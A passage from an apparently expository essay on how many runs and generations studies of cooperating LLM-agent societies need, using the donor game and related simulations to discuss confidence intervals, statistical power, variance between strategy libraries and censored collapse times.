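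This estimate also puts the typical Claude society almost exactly at the supposed threshold. If that is right, a small prompt change that moved the founders five points up or down could make the same model look reliably cooperative or unable to cooperate.

### An experiment that would decide it

Observing more runs can show that generous founders correlate with success, but a researcher has to choose the founders to show that they cause it.

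Founders take little compute to produce because the model writes their strategies before any game begins. A researcher could collect several hundred, measure how much each one gives in short trial games, and assemble founding groups with average donations from 35% to 65%, in steps of five percentage points. Each group would then play ten generations under the normal rules, with several runs at every level. The researcher would decide beforehand to judge the runs by the average donation in generation ten.

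If there is a threshold, the share of successful runs should jump from almost none to almost all as the founding level rises by a few points. Near the threshold, the runs should split into generous and selfish ones with few in between, and far from it, a few extra points should hardly matter. If founders matter but there is no threshold, giving in generation ten should rise gradually with the founding level. If founders don't matter, every level should produce the same mixture of outcomes. Twenty runs at each of seven levels would have cost about $1,430 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2024 prices.

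Groups sorted in this way would still differ in more than generosity, since a model that opens with a large gift may also write a more forgiving response rule. A second set of founding groups should therefore share the same response rules and differ only in the opening number. If success still varies with the opening number, the starting level is the cause. Otherwise, the founding average only reflected differences in the rules.

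The existing runs offer an easier way to check for a threshold. The fifteen Claude runs contain 135 steps from one generation to the next, and a researcher could plot the average donation in each generation against the average in the following one. If there is a threshold, generations just below it should usually be followed by less generous ones, and generations just above it by more generous ones. Steps from the same run are not independent, and few may fall near the threshold, but a clear change of direction at about 48% would still be good evidence for one.

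Hughes raises the related question of hysteresis in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Some materials change phase at one temperature when heated and change back only at a much lower one. To look for the same effect in the donor game, a researcher could slowly raise the multiplier on gifts until a selfish society starts to cooperate, then lower it again. If cooperation survives at multipliers that were too low to start it, the society's state depends on its history as well as on the current rules.

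### No rerun with current models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full experiment with current models. This is surprising, because the code is public and Hughes said on The Cognitive Revolution that testing another model meant little more than changing an API key. The closest thing to a repeat is *Implementation of the Paper*, for which the GitHub user CakeCrusher rewrote the simulation and posted charts from one run with the original settings. The notes do not name the model, and one run cannot show how much outcomes vary.

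Later studies have changed the question or the game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) keeps a donation game but studies whether public gossip can support cooperation among self-interested agents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an earlier evolutionary experiment to four newer models from three providers. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can repay each other directly, whereas the donor game is meant to prevent direct repayment.

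Willis and colleagues come closest in scale, with 100 independent runs for each game and group size. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared resources and common risks. When users copied whichever strategies scored highest, large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while cooperation partly survived in two of the games when groups had four members. These results are a reason not to assume that newer models will cooperate over many generations, but they do not show how those models would behave in the donor game, where agents can refuse to help a particular free rider. The published strategy shares are also averages over all 100 runs, so they would look the same whether every run ended mostly selfish or a few ended cooperative and the rest entirely selfish.

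## How many runs a claim needs

Estimating how often a model's societies cooperate takes many runs, and detecting a small difference between two models can take hundreds. Researchers can calculate how many runs they need with standard statistics, counting each run as one observation.

### Five runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three successes in five donor-game runs give a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for its true success rate. If the true rate were 15%, three or more successes in five would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

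| Runs | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

Even if a model succeeds in all five runs, the confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 48%, so it may still fail about half the time.

Suppose models A and B are each run five times, and three of A's runs succeed but none of B's do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models do not differ. There are 120 ways to place three successes among ten runs. Ten put all three in A and ten put all three in B, so *p* is 20/120, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence of a difference.

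The same ten runs can also give *p* = 0.008. Suppose A's societies end with donors giving 82%, 79%, 76%, 31% and 24%, while B's end with 19%, 15%, 12%, 11% and 8%. Every A run then finishes above every B run. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them put the five highest results in one group, so *p* is 2/252.

Both calculations are right, because they test different claims. Fisher's test uses only whether each run passed a threshold, here 50%, so a society that gives 31% and one that gives 8% both count as failures. The ranking uses the order of all ten results and is good evidence that the two models differ in some way. But it would give the same result even if none of A's runs had passed 50%, so it can't establish that A succeeds more often. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the results, since otherwise they may be tempted to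 report whichever *p*-value is smaller.

Having so few runs also limits how small a *p*-value can get. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a group of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, including autonomy and fairness, every governed run beat every unconstrained run (*p* = 0.0079). The study made 15 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many requires *p* to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so none of the results counted as significant. No result could have met that threshold, because 0.0079 is the lowest value that five runs per group can produce. With six runs per group, if every run in one group had beaten every run in the other, *p* would have been 0.0022, which is low enough.

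### Outcomes that occur in few runs

If an outcome occurs in a share *p* of runs, then *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of runs with the outcome | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
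| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

A model whose societies collapse in one run out of ten will probably show no collapses in five runs. At 95% confidence, five runs without a collapse rule out only collapse rates above 45%.

Huang, Morvan and colleagues (2019), in *SPSC*, measured how often a moderate batch of runs misses a possible outcome. Their simulation contains predators, prey and vegetation but no language model, so 30,000 runs with the same settings were feasible. Predators and prey both survived in 98.1% of these runs, only the predators died out in 1.26%, and both died out in 0.65%. The researchers then ran 1,000 batches of 50 runs each. Only 10% of the batches contained all three outcomes.

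Huang and colleagues doubled that figure, to 20%, by copying runs partway through. They divide the simulation into five stages. After each stage, an algorithm sorts the 50 runs into 15 groups of similar ones, keeps the most typical run in each group, and copies these until there are 50 again. Unusual runs get about as many copies as common ones, and the researchers allow for this when they estimate probabilities. A similar method should work in the donor game, with copies made every second generation. It would use little computation to look for rare collapses, although copies share a history and so do not count as independent runs.

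### Telling two models apart

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with *p* below 0.05 as the standard for detection. If two models have true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of runs each model needs is about

*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

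| True success rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 23 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 |

Fisher's exact test is more conservative than this formula and requires about 28 runs per model in the first case. With only five runs per model, the difference can be significant only if one model has at least four more successes than the other. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, that would happen about 14% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss even a difference this large.

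For an average, such as the share that donors give in the last generation, the number depends on how much runs vary. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, each model needs about

*n* = 15.7 σ² / δ².

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points on an ordinary agent test, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. These figures fit the formula if σ is about 1.5 points. But if half of a model's donor-game societies end up giving 80% and half giving 10%, σ is 35 points, and detecting a 10-point difference in the average would take about 190 runs per model. Run counts recommended for other kinds of AI tests can therefore be far too low for simulations with two possible end states.

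In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), a difference of the same size is clear for one agent and doubtful for another. The agents spend energy on every token they generate, earn it by answering questions correctly, and shut down when they run out. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and ran each version five times. Under the group goal, two of the agents each stayed active 5.2 rounds longer on average. For the agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, the average rose from 5.2 to 10.4 rounds, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.7, so the gain is five times its standard error. For the agent running on Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 14.0 to 19.2 rounds, but with standard deviations of 9.5 and 2.6, so the gain is only 1.2 times its standard error. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 29 runs of each version. Hansen and colleagues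 warn that five runs are few and that small differences may not be real.

A researcher can sometimes manage with fewer runs by pairing them. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that if two conditions share some of their randomness, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them varies less. If each condition has variance σ² and the paired results have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. Hansen and colleagues reuse the same five seeds in every setting, which gives the agents the same job offers, but they report the spread of each setting separately. The spread of the five paired differences would show whether the pairing helped. In the donor game, a researcher could start two conditions, such as long and short traces, from the same founding strategies. This reduces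 the number of runs needed by more when the founders have more influence on the outcome.

### Averages of two clusters

If three runs end with donors giving 80% and two end with donors giving 10%, the mean is 52% with a standard error of 17 points. No run ended within one standard error of that mean (35% to 69%).

More runs make this summary more misleading, because readers can mistake a precise mean for precise knowledge of how the model behaves. After 500 runs in the same proportions, the standard error of the mean would be 1.5 points, but the next society would still end nearly 30 points above the mean or more than 40 below it.

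Reporting how many runs ended in each cluster, and the typical level of cooperation within each, is more informative than reporting only the average. Readers can then tell whether an intervention raised the average by making more societies succeed or by making the successful ones more generous. Plotting every run as a dot takes no more space than a bar with an error line, and it lets readers see whether there are clusters.

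A few runs can also suggest two clusters where there are none. If outcomes were spread evenly between 10% and 80%, five runs would leave the middle third of that range empty 13% of the time. With ten runs the chance falls to 1.7%, and with 20 it is about 0.03%. These odds apply only if the researcher specified where the gap would be before seeing the results, since a small set of runs always has a gap somewhere.

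### Five hundred runs of one library

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports 500 evolutionary runs per condition. Before the runs, each model writes 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) and translates them into Python. Each run starts with four agents of each type, and in every match an agent plays a randomly chosen strategy of its own type. A Moran process continues until all twelve agents are the same type. The runs cost almost nothing because they don't call a language model.

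Using more runs corrected a mistake about the effect of noise, which flips 10% of the players' moves in some conditions. At 100 runs per condition, noise seemed to help cooperation for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the default prompt. At 500 runs, cooperators took over less often with noise than without it, by 6 percentage points. Such a reversal is unsurprising, because with 100 runs per condition the difference between two rates near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a true loss of 6 points would look like a gain almost one time in five.

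Even 500 runs are barely enough to show a loss under noise for this one model and prompt. The standard error is still about 3 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly 0 to 12 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6 points would require more than 1,000 runs per condition. The evidence that noise does harm is much stronger across the whole study, because aggressive takeovers became more common under noise in all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

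Extra runs of a new model can't make up for a small sample of the old one. Zúñiga Bolívar found that noise lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation by an average of 6 points, compared with 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study. That study probably used 100 runs per condition, which gives the 7-point improvement a standard error of about 7.8 points. A million runs of the newer model would reduce the standard error only to 7.1. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore treats the improvement as suggestive rather than as a finding.

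None of these standard errors include a larger source of uncertainty, which is that each combination of model and prompt had only one library of strategies. If the model wrote another 75 strategies, they might be somewhat more forgiving or more easily exploited, and the results of all 500 runs would shift together. Every run of the donor game begins with newly written founding strategies, so by that standard the 500 runs all reuse a single sample.

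To see how much this matters, write the result of run *r* with library *l* as

*y* = μ + *a_l* + *e_lr*,

where μ is the model's long-run average, *a_l* is the amount by which library *l* differs from it, and *e_lr* is the luck of the individual run. Let *s_L* be the standard deviation between libraries and *s_R* the standard deviation between runs of the same library. Averaging *R* runs of one library reduces the variance from luck to *s_R*²/*R*, but leaves the library's own variance, *s_L*², untouched. Averaging over *L* independent libraries then divides both by *L*, so the standard error is

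√(*s_L*²/*L* + *s_R*²/(*LR*)).

Nobody has measured *s_L* for these models. Suppose it is 10 percentage points and *s_R* is 50 points, which is about right for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near one half.

| Libraries | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.6 points |
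| 20 | 5 | 100 | 5.5 points |

A calculation that ignores libraries gives a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 runs, which is the figure Zúñiga Bolívar reports. On these assumptions, that figure is too small by a factor of more than four, and 100 runs spread over 20 libraries would be nearly twice as precise as 500 runs on one. If libraries differed by only 2 points, however, the true standard error would be 3.0 points, and the reported figure would be nearly right. You can't tell which is true from a single library, but even five would give a rough idea.

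Dropping the assumption could weaken some of the study's clearest results. With the default prompt and no noise, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 2% for each of the other three models. These differences are about seven times their standard errors. If fresh Gemini libraries varied by 5 percentage points, and those of the other models not at all, the differences would be only about 2.3 times their standard errors. Zúñiga Bolívar says his verdicts apply only to the libraries he tested.

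An erratum to the study gives a hint that libraries matter. Two of the Gemini 3.1 Pro libraries had been cut short by mistake and contained 21 and 7 strategies. With complete replacements, the most common winner for one of the prompts changed from neutral to cooperative. A truncated library is not a fair sample of what the model would write, so the change does not measure *s_L*, but no number of extra runs would have exposed the error. (The paper's conclusion still gives a total of 4,800 runs, which would be right for 100 per condition. Its 48 conditions of 500 make 24,000.)

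When a new library costs *C_L* and a run costs *C_R*, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

*R* = (*s_R*/*s_L*) √(*C_L*/*C_R*)

runs of each library. With the values above, and a library that costs as much as 100 runs, that means 50 runs per library. Researchers whose runs are nearly free should spend most of their money on new libraries.

The same problem arises whenever runs share something determined by chance. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions become alike, has 468 runs from 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three seeds. Its intervals are calculated by resampling these combinations, each with all its runs. According to the study, the intervals are probably still too narrow because the seeds are not independent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids part of the problem by drawing new tasks, facts and networks for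 every seed.

### When to stop

A power analysis requires a guess, before the experiment starts, about how much runs will vary and how large a difference matters. Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, argue that this is the wrong approach for computer simulations. A researcher can always add runs, so any difference will eventually become statistically significant, however trivial it is. They propose to stop when the variance settles, using what they call the Ω test:

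1. Do at least 30 runs and calculate *Z* = 100 × variance / mean for each outcome of interest.
2. Add one run, recalculate *Z* and record how much it changed.
3. Stop when the change in every outcome has stayed below a chosen limit, Ω, for a chosen number of runs in a row.

With enough runs, even a trivial difference can become statistically significant. In a power analysis, the researcher can address this by naming the smallest difference that would matter, and then ignoring smaller ones even if they are significant. Also, when a run costs several dollars, few people can afford enough runs to make trivial differences significant.

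The Ω test does have the advantage of not using the difference between conditions, so a researcher can't use it to stop adding runs as soon as that difference becomes significant. When no difference exists, someone who checks for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

Its weakness is that the variance can settle before the estimate is precise. Suppose each run scores 1 if the society cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, and the success rate is 60%. *Z* is then roughly the percentage of runs that failed. After *x* runs, another failure raises it by about 60/*x* and another success lowers it by about 40/*x*. If Ω is 1 and the change must stay below it for ten runs in a row, the experiment will end after about 70 runs, whatever the researcher wants to know. The 95% interval for the success rate is then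 about 48% to 72%. This is enough to tell the model from one that succeeds 20% of the time, but often not from one that succeeds 40% of the time.

The limit also depends on the units. If the researcher scores the same runs as 0 and 100, *Z* becomes 100 times larger, and the same Ω requires about 6,000 runs. Lofgren and colleagues want a threshold that every field can share, but dividing the variance by the mean does not provide one. Dividing by the square of the mean would at least remove the units.

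The estimated variance across runs can stabilize before a rare outcome has appeared. An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in the first 40 runs, and one that occurs in 1% has a 67% chance.

For societies of language models, it makes more sense to stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision. Estimating a success rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 runs. To compare models, a researcher can do a pilot of about ten runs per model, use the spread of the results in a power analysis, and then fix the final number of runs in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, treats ten runs as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable, and recommends many more when rare extremes matter.

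### Run counts in recent studies

Most recent simulations of agent societies fall below or near that minimum. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses ten runs per condition by default and 25 for one comparison between agent designs, but only five for its robustness checks. Using so few runs for robustness checks is risky because a researcher may see no change only because the test lacks power. With five runs in each group, a difference must be about two standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

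| Study | Independent runs per condition |
|---|---|
| *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | 3 seeds for each model and topic |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 5, with 10 more for one model |
| Hansen and colleagues | 5 |
| *Social Networks of LLM Agents* | Usually 5, up to 24 |
| *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* | Usually 10, from 5 to 25 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 500, all on one library |

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated the evolution of morality with 20 runs in four settings. Each run begins with eight hunter-gatherers, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who care in return, and universal agents about everyone. Children always inherit their parents' type. A type survives a run if it has any members left at step 80, so several types can survive the same run.

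| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents survived in six of the eight baseline runs, which gives an interval of 35% to 97%. Repeats of the baseline on two other models support this result, with kin-focused agents the leading type in seven of eight runs on one model and five of eight on the other. Pooling the three models gives 18 of 24 runs and an interval of 53% to 90%, but this interval applies to the average across the models, not to any one of them.

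The comparisons between settings are weaker. Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the four under scarcity (*p* = 0.06). Zhou and colleagues also argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because nobody can misread unconditional kindness. Universal agents survived in all four runs with moral types hidden, compared with four of eight in the baseline, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five (*p* = 0.21). Zhou and colleagues count the setting with less communication as further support, yet reciprocal agents survived more often there. The explanation may be right, but testing it would take more runs. If the true survival rates were 100% and 50%, Fisher's exact test would need about 12 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

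In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum 30 times. Each run covers 30 simulated days, during which agents with no memory of their own post links and comments. The researchers compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. They write that nearly all studies of this kind report a single run.

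For this forum, 30 runs are plenty to estimate most averages. Across nine main measures, the standard deviation between runs was below 12% of the mean, so the standard error of a 30-run average is at most about 2% of the mean. With five runs, it would be at most about 5%. The runs may be so alike partly because the agents lack memory, which gives early accidents few ways to compound.

Comparisons with the real forum are less precise. Tomašević and colleagues calculate that their design has 80% power, at a strict significance level of 0.01, only for differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations, so they caution against treating overlapping intervals as proof that the simulation matches reality. A simulation can also reproduce a community's average without reproducing how much it varies over time. The simulated forum averaged 593 new threads per month and the real one 569, but the standard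 deviation was 32 threads in the simulation and 146 in the real forum. Some of the real forum's variation must come from changes in the site and the news over the years, which the simulation leaves out.

The same 30 runs would be much less useful in a donor game with two end states. If the standard deviation between runs is 35 points, the design would reliably detect a difference in average giving only if it were at least 32 points (0.91 standard deviations), which is very large.

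### What the runs cost

Vallinder and Hughes wanted to draw reliable conclusions from "inexpensive experiments". Their main comparison, with five runs per model, cost only $86 at 2024 prices.

| Purpose | Runs | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| See an outcome that occurs in 5% of Claude runs | 59 | $602 |
| Tell Claude from GPT-4o if their success rates are 60% and 20% | 23 of each | $394 |
| The same for 60% and 40% | 97 of each | $1,660 |
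| The same for 55% and 45% | 392 of each | $6,707 |

A modest research grant could have paid for all but the last of these. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheapest model, 97 runs would have cost less than $9, so price is no reason to stop at five.

Models as capable as those of 2024 now cost far less. At a tenth of the old price, even the comparison with 392 runs per model would cost about $670. The saving is smaller for models that reason at length, because they generate many more tokens per decision, and people often most want to test the newest models.

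Researchers who run open models on their own machines avoid per-token fees but still need computing time. Tomašević and colleagues completed 30 runs this way, while Hansen and colleagues say that limited computing resources restricted how many times they could repeat their experiments. Turning strategies into code, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, removes most of the computation from a run, but the agents can then no longer rewrite their strategies in response to what they see. This method is better suited to studying which strategies spread than to studying how a model changes the strategies it inherits.

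## How many generations a claim needs

Vallinder and Hughes stopped every run of the donor game after ten generations. More ten-generation runs would give a more precise picture of the tenth generation, but they would not directly show what happens in the twentieth. Several Gemini runs crashed before the tenth generation, and they would have counted as successes if they had crashed a few generations later.

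Ten generations are enough to show that cooperation grew in the runs studied, since this is a claim about an early trend. To show that cooperation is stable, a run has to continue well after the society has become cooperative, since a stable state must last for a while. Observation alone cannot establish that cooperation has won permanently, because a society that has cooperated for a thousand generations may still collapse in the next.

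A claim that an outcome is permanent has to be justified from the simulation's rules. For example, fixation is permanent when agents copy strategies word for word, and mathematicians call such a state *absorbing*. The donor game has no absorbing state, because a new agent can always write a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that societies below a threshold are "doomed to mutual defection", but ten generations could not show that the defection is permanent.

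### Ergodicity and slow convergence

In an ergodic process, early accidents almost certainly stop mattering in the long run. The share of time that a long enough run spends in each state does not depend on where it started.

The 20-agent simulation of cooperation in *Axelrod's metanorms models* is ergodic because mutation can, in principle, take the population from any state to any other in one generation.

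With 20 agents that each have one of 64 strategies, the population has 64^20, or about 10^36, possible states. A run of a million generations can visit at most one in 10^30 of them. Researchers therefore group the states into a few broad conditions, such as "cooperative" and "collapsed", and ask how long a population takes to move between these conditions.

### A society with two states

Suppose a cooperative society collapses with probability 0.05 in each generation, and a collapsed one recovers with probability 0.01. If *p_n* is the probability that a society is cooperative after *n* generations, then

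*p*_(*n*+1) = 0.95 *p_n* + 0.01 (1 − *p_n*) = 0.01 + 0.94 *p_n*.

In the long run the probability stops changing, so *p* = 0.01 + 0.94*p*, which gives *p* = 1/6, or about 17%. Each generation removes 6% of the remaining distance from this value:

*p_n* = 1/6 + (*p*_0 − 1/6) × 0.94^*n*.

| Generations after the start | Cooperative, if it started cooperative | Cooperative, if it started collapsed |
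|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 62% | 8% |
| 20 | 41% | 12% |
| 50 | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 17% | 17% |

The society's cooperative spells last 20 generations on average and its collapsed spells last 100, so over a long period it spends five sixths of its time in collapse. A researcher who simulated only ten generations would conclude that the starting state matters a great deal and that most cooperative societies last. Those conclusions would be right about the first ten generations but not about the long run.

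The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and the speed of convergence depends on their sum. If both rates were ten times smaller, the long-run share would still be 17%, but 95% of societies that started cooperative would be cooperative ten generations later. Short simulations can therefore show almost unbroken cooperation even if the process mostly produces collapse in the long run.

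A researcher can test whether a simulation runs for enough generations by starting some runs with generous founders and others with selfish ones. In the example, the two groups differ by 54 percentage points after ten generations and by less than 5 points after 49. If the groups still differ at the end, the results depend on the starting conditions as well as the model. If they have converged, running for longer is unlikely to change the averages much, unless the model has a third state that neither group has reached.

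### A norm that held for a hundred generations

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described a simulation with about as many runs as the donor game and ten times as many generations. Each of its 20 agents has a level of boldness, which governs how readily it defects, and a level of vengefulness, its chance of punishing a defector it has seen. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Punishing takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector. In one version, agents can also punish anyone who saw a defection and didn't punish it, a rule Axelrod called a metanorm. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm against defection became established every time.

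Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but by the end it had collapsed in most of them.

Once nobody defects, vengeful agents have nobody to punish, so they score the same as forgiving ones and vengefulness drifts at random. If it has drifted low enough by the time a bold mutant appears, the mutant defects unpunished, outscores everyone else and spreads, and cooperation collapses. Five runs of 100 generations almost never reach this collapse.

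How long the norm lasts also depends on seemingly minor details of the program. When nobody defects, all the scores are equal, and under Axelrod's rule every agent qualifies for two copies. The program must then delete half of the copies at random, which speeds up drift. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) made only one copy of each agent in this case. After a million generations, 128 of 1,000 runs (13%) ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70% under the original rule. The 13% may still have been rising when the runs stopped, so the long-run share could be higher.

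In Galan and Izquierdo's version, lowering the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% per bit brought the collapse forward from about 300,000 generations to about 25,000. But when Mahmoud and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, no run collapsed within 400,000 generations. The norm may be much more stable at that rate, or may just take longer to collapse. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that population size, the strength of selection and the mutation rate affect how long such dynamics take, as well as whether cooperation evolves. So no single number of generations is right for every simulation.

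### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Some populations never settle. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) analysed a finite population with three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switches away from it while the others keep to it does worse. Classical theory, which assumes an infinitely large population, would suggest a population of defectors.

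The population goes through a cycle in which tit-for-tat replaces defectors, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat, and defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators and take over again. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains why unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat when players make mistakes, even though tit-for-tat cooperates with itself. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliatory defections, which unconditional cooperators avoid.

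Imhof and colleagues also found that the population can spend almost all of its time playing tit-for-tat, even though it repeatedly abandons that strategy. A researcher who watched only the first rise or a single collapse might conclude too early that cooperation had won or failed. The average over many cycles would show that the population mostly cooperates.

Early simulations were often too short to show cooperation emerging and collapsing in cycles. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss a 1993 study that reported cooperation emerging from a population of defectors. Its runs, mostly 200 generations long, were too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. A 1991 study with runs of up to 90,000 generations did find cycles.

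García and van Veelen argue that no strategy in this game is safe from invasion. A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents can always spread by drift, and its presence can allow a second mutant to invade that could not have done so alone. In simulations with more than 500 agents, these indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions out of equilibrium.

Their result doesn't transfer directly to the donor game, where reputation replaces direct repayment and a language model writes the new strategies instead of blind mutation. Deliberately written strategies may preserve safeguards that blind mutation would lose. However, the same weakness could arise, since newcomers lose nothing by dropping the rule for refusing free riders when there are no free riders. Average giving would stay high while the society became easier to exploit.

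A researcher could look for this without simulating more generations by adding one selfish agent to each of several copies of the society, some taken from generation three and some from generation ten. If the selfish agent survives more often in the later copies, the society's defences have weakened, even if its donations have risen.

### Runs that have not collapsed yet

If a society is still cooperating when a run ends, researchers know only that any collapse would come after the last simulated generation. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Researchers can go wrong by treating these runs as if they would never collapse or by leaving them out.

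Suppose five societies start out cooperative. One collapses in generation 4, another in generation 7, and three are still cooperative after generation 10. The five runs together contain 4 + 7 + 30 = 41 generations in which a collapse could have happened, so two collapses give a rate of 4.9% per generation. At that rate, a society would last about 20 generations on average. Averaging only the two known collapse times gives 5.5 generations, which leaves out the three societies that hadn't collapsed.

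If none of the five runs collapses, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a constant rate *h*, the chance of seeing no collapse in 50 generations is (1 − *h*)^50. This falls to 5% when

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

Five runs without a collapse, 50 generations in total, are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as about 6% per generation, at 95% confidence. (A common shortcut for this limit is to divide 3 by the number of generations observed.) A society with that rate has about a 45% chance of collapsing within the next ten generations. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at the same confidence would take 299 generations without a collapse.

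Axelrod's five runs of his metanorms model add up to 500 generations without a collapse. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the chance of collapse per generation. At that rate, a norm would have a 99.75% chance of collapsing within the next thousand generations, so the later failures don't conflict with his data.

This calculation doesn't fit Vallinder and Hughes's three successful Claude runs, which count as successes because they had not collapsed by generation ten. To estimate a collapse rate properly, a researcher has to decide in advance when a society counts as cooperative, count generations from the point where it first meets that definition, and include every run that does. The definition should also ignore brief fluctuations. García and van Veelen, for example, treat a population as in the same state as long as one strategy makes up at least 90% of it, so a few short-lived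 mutants don't count as a transition.

All of these estimates assume that the rate is constant over time and across societies. Differences between founders can easily break that assumption. Suppose half of all societies have a 10% chance of collapsing in each generation and the other half never collapse. After ten generations, 67% are still cooperative. A constant rate fitted to that figure predicts 14% after 50 generations, but the real share would be just over 50%, because nearly all the fragile societies would have collapsed by then.

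The collapse rate can also rise as a run goes on, as it would if safeguards slowly eroded. Ten generations without a collapse would then be little evidence about generation 30. A researcher can check for this by comparing the collapse rate in, for example, generations 1 to 10 with the rate in generations 11 to 20, but only if some runs last that long.

### Two thousand generations of fixed strategies

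Willis and colleagues could run 2,000 generations because their models wrote all the strategies beforehand, as computer code. Each of three models wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in all. In the public goods game, each member receives an equal share of twice the group's total contributions. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they harvest it too fast.

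The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they play in groups of 4 or 64, and then each user compares results with one random peer. If the peer's payoff is higher by Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user copies the peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

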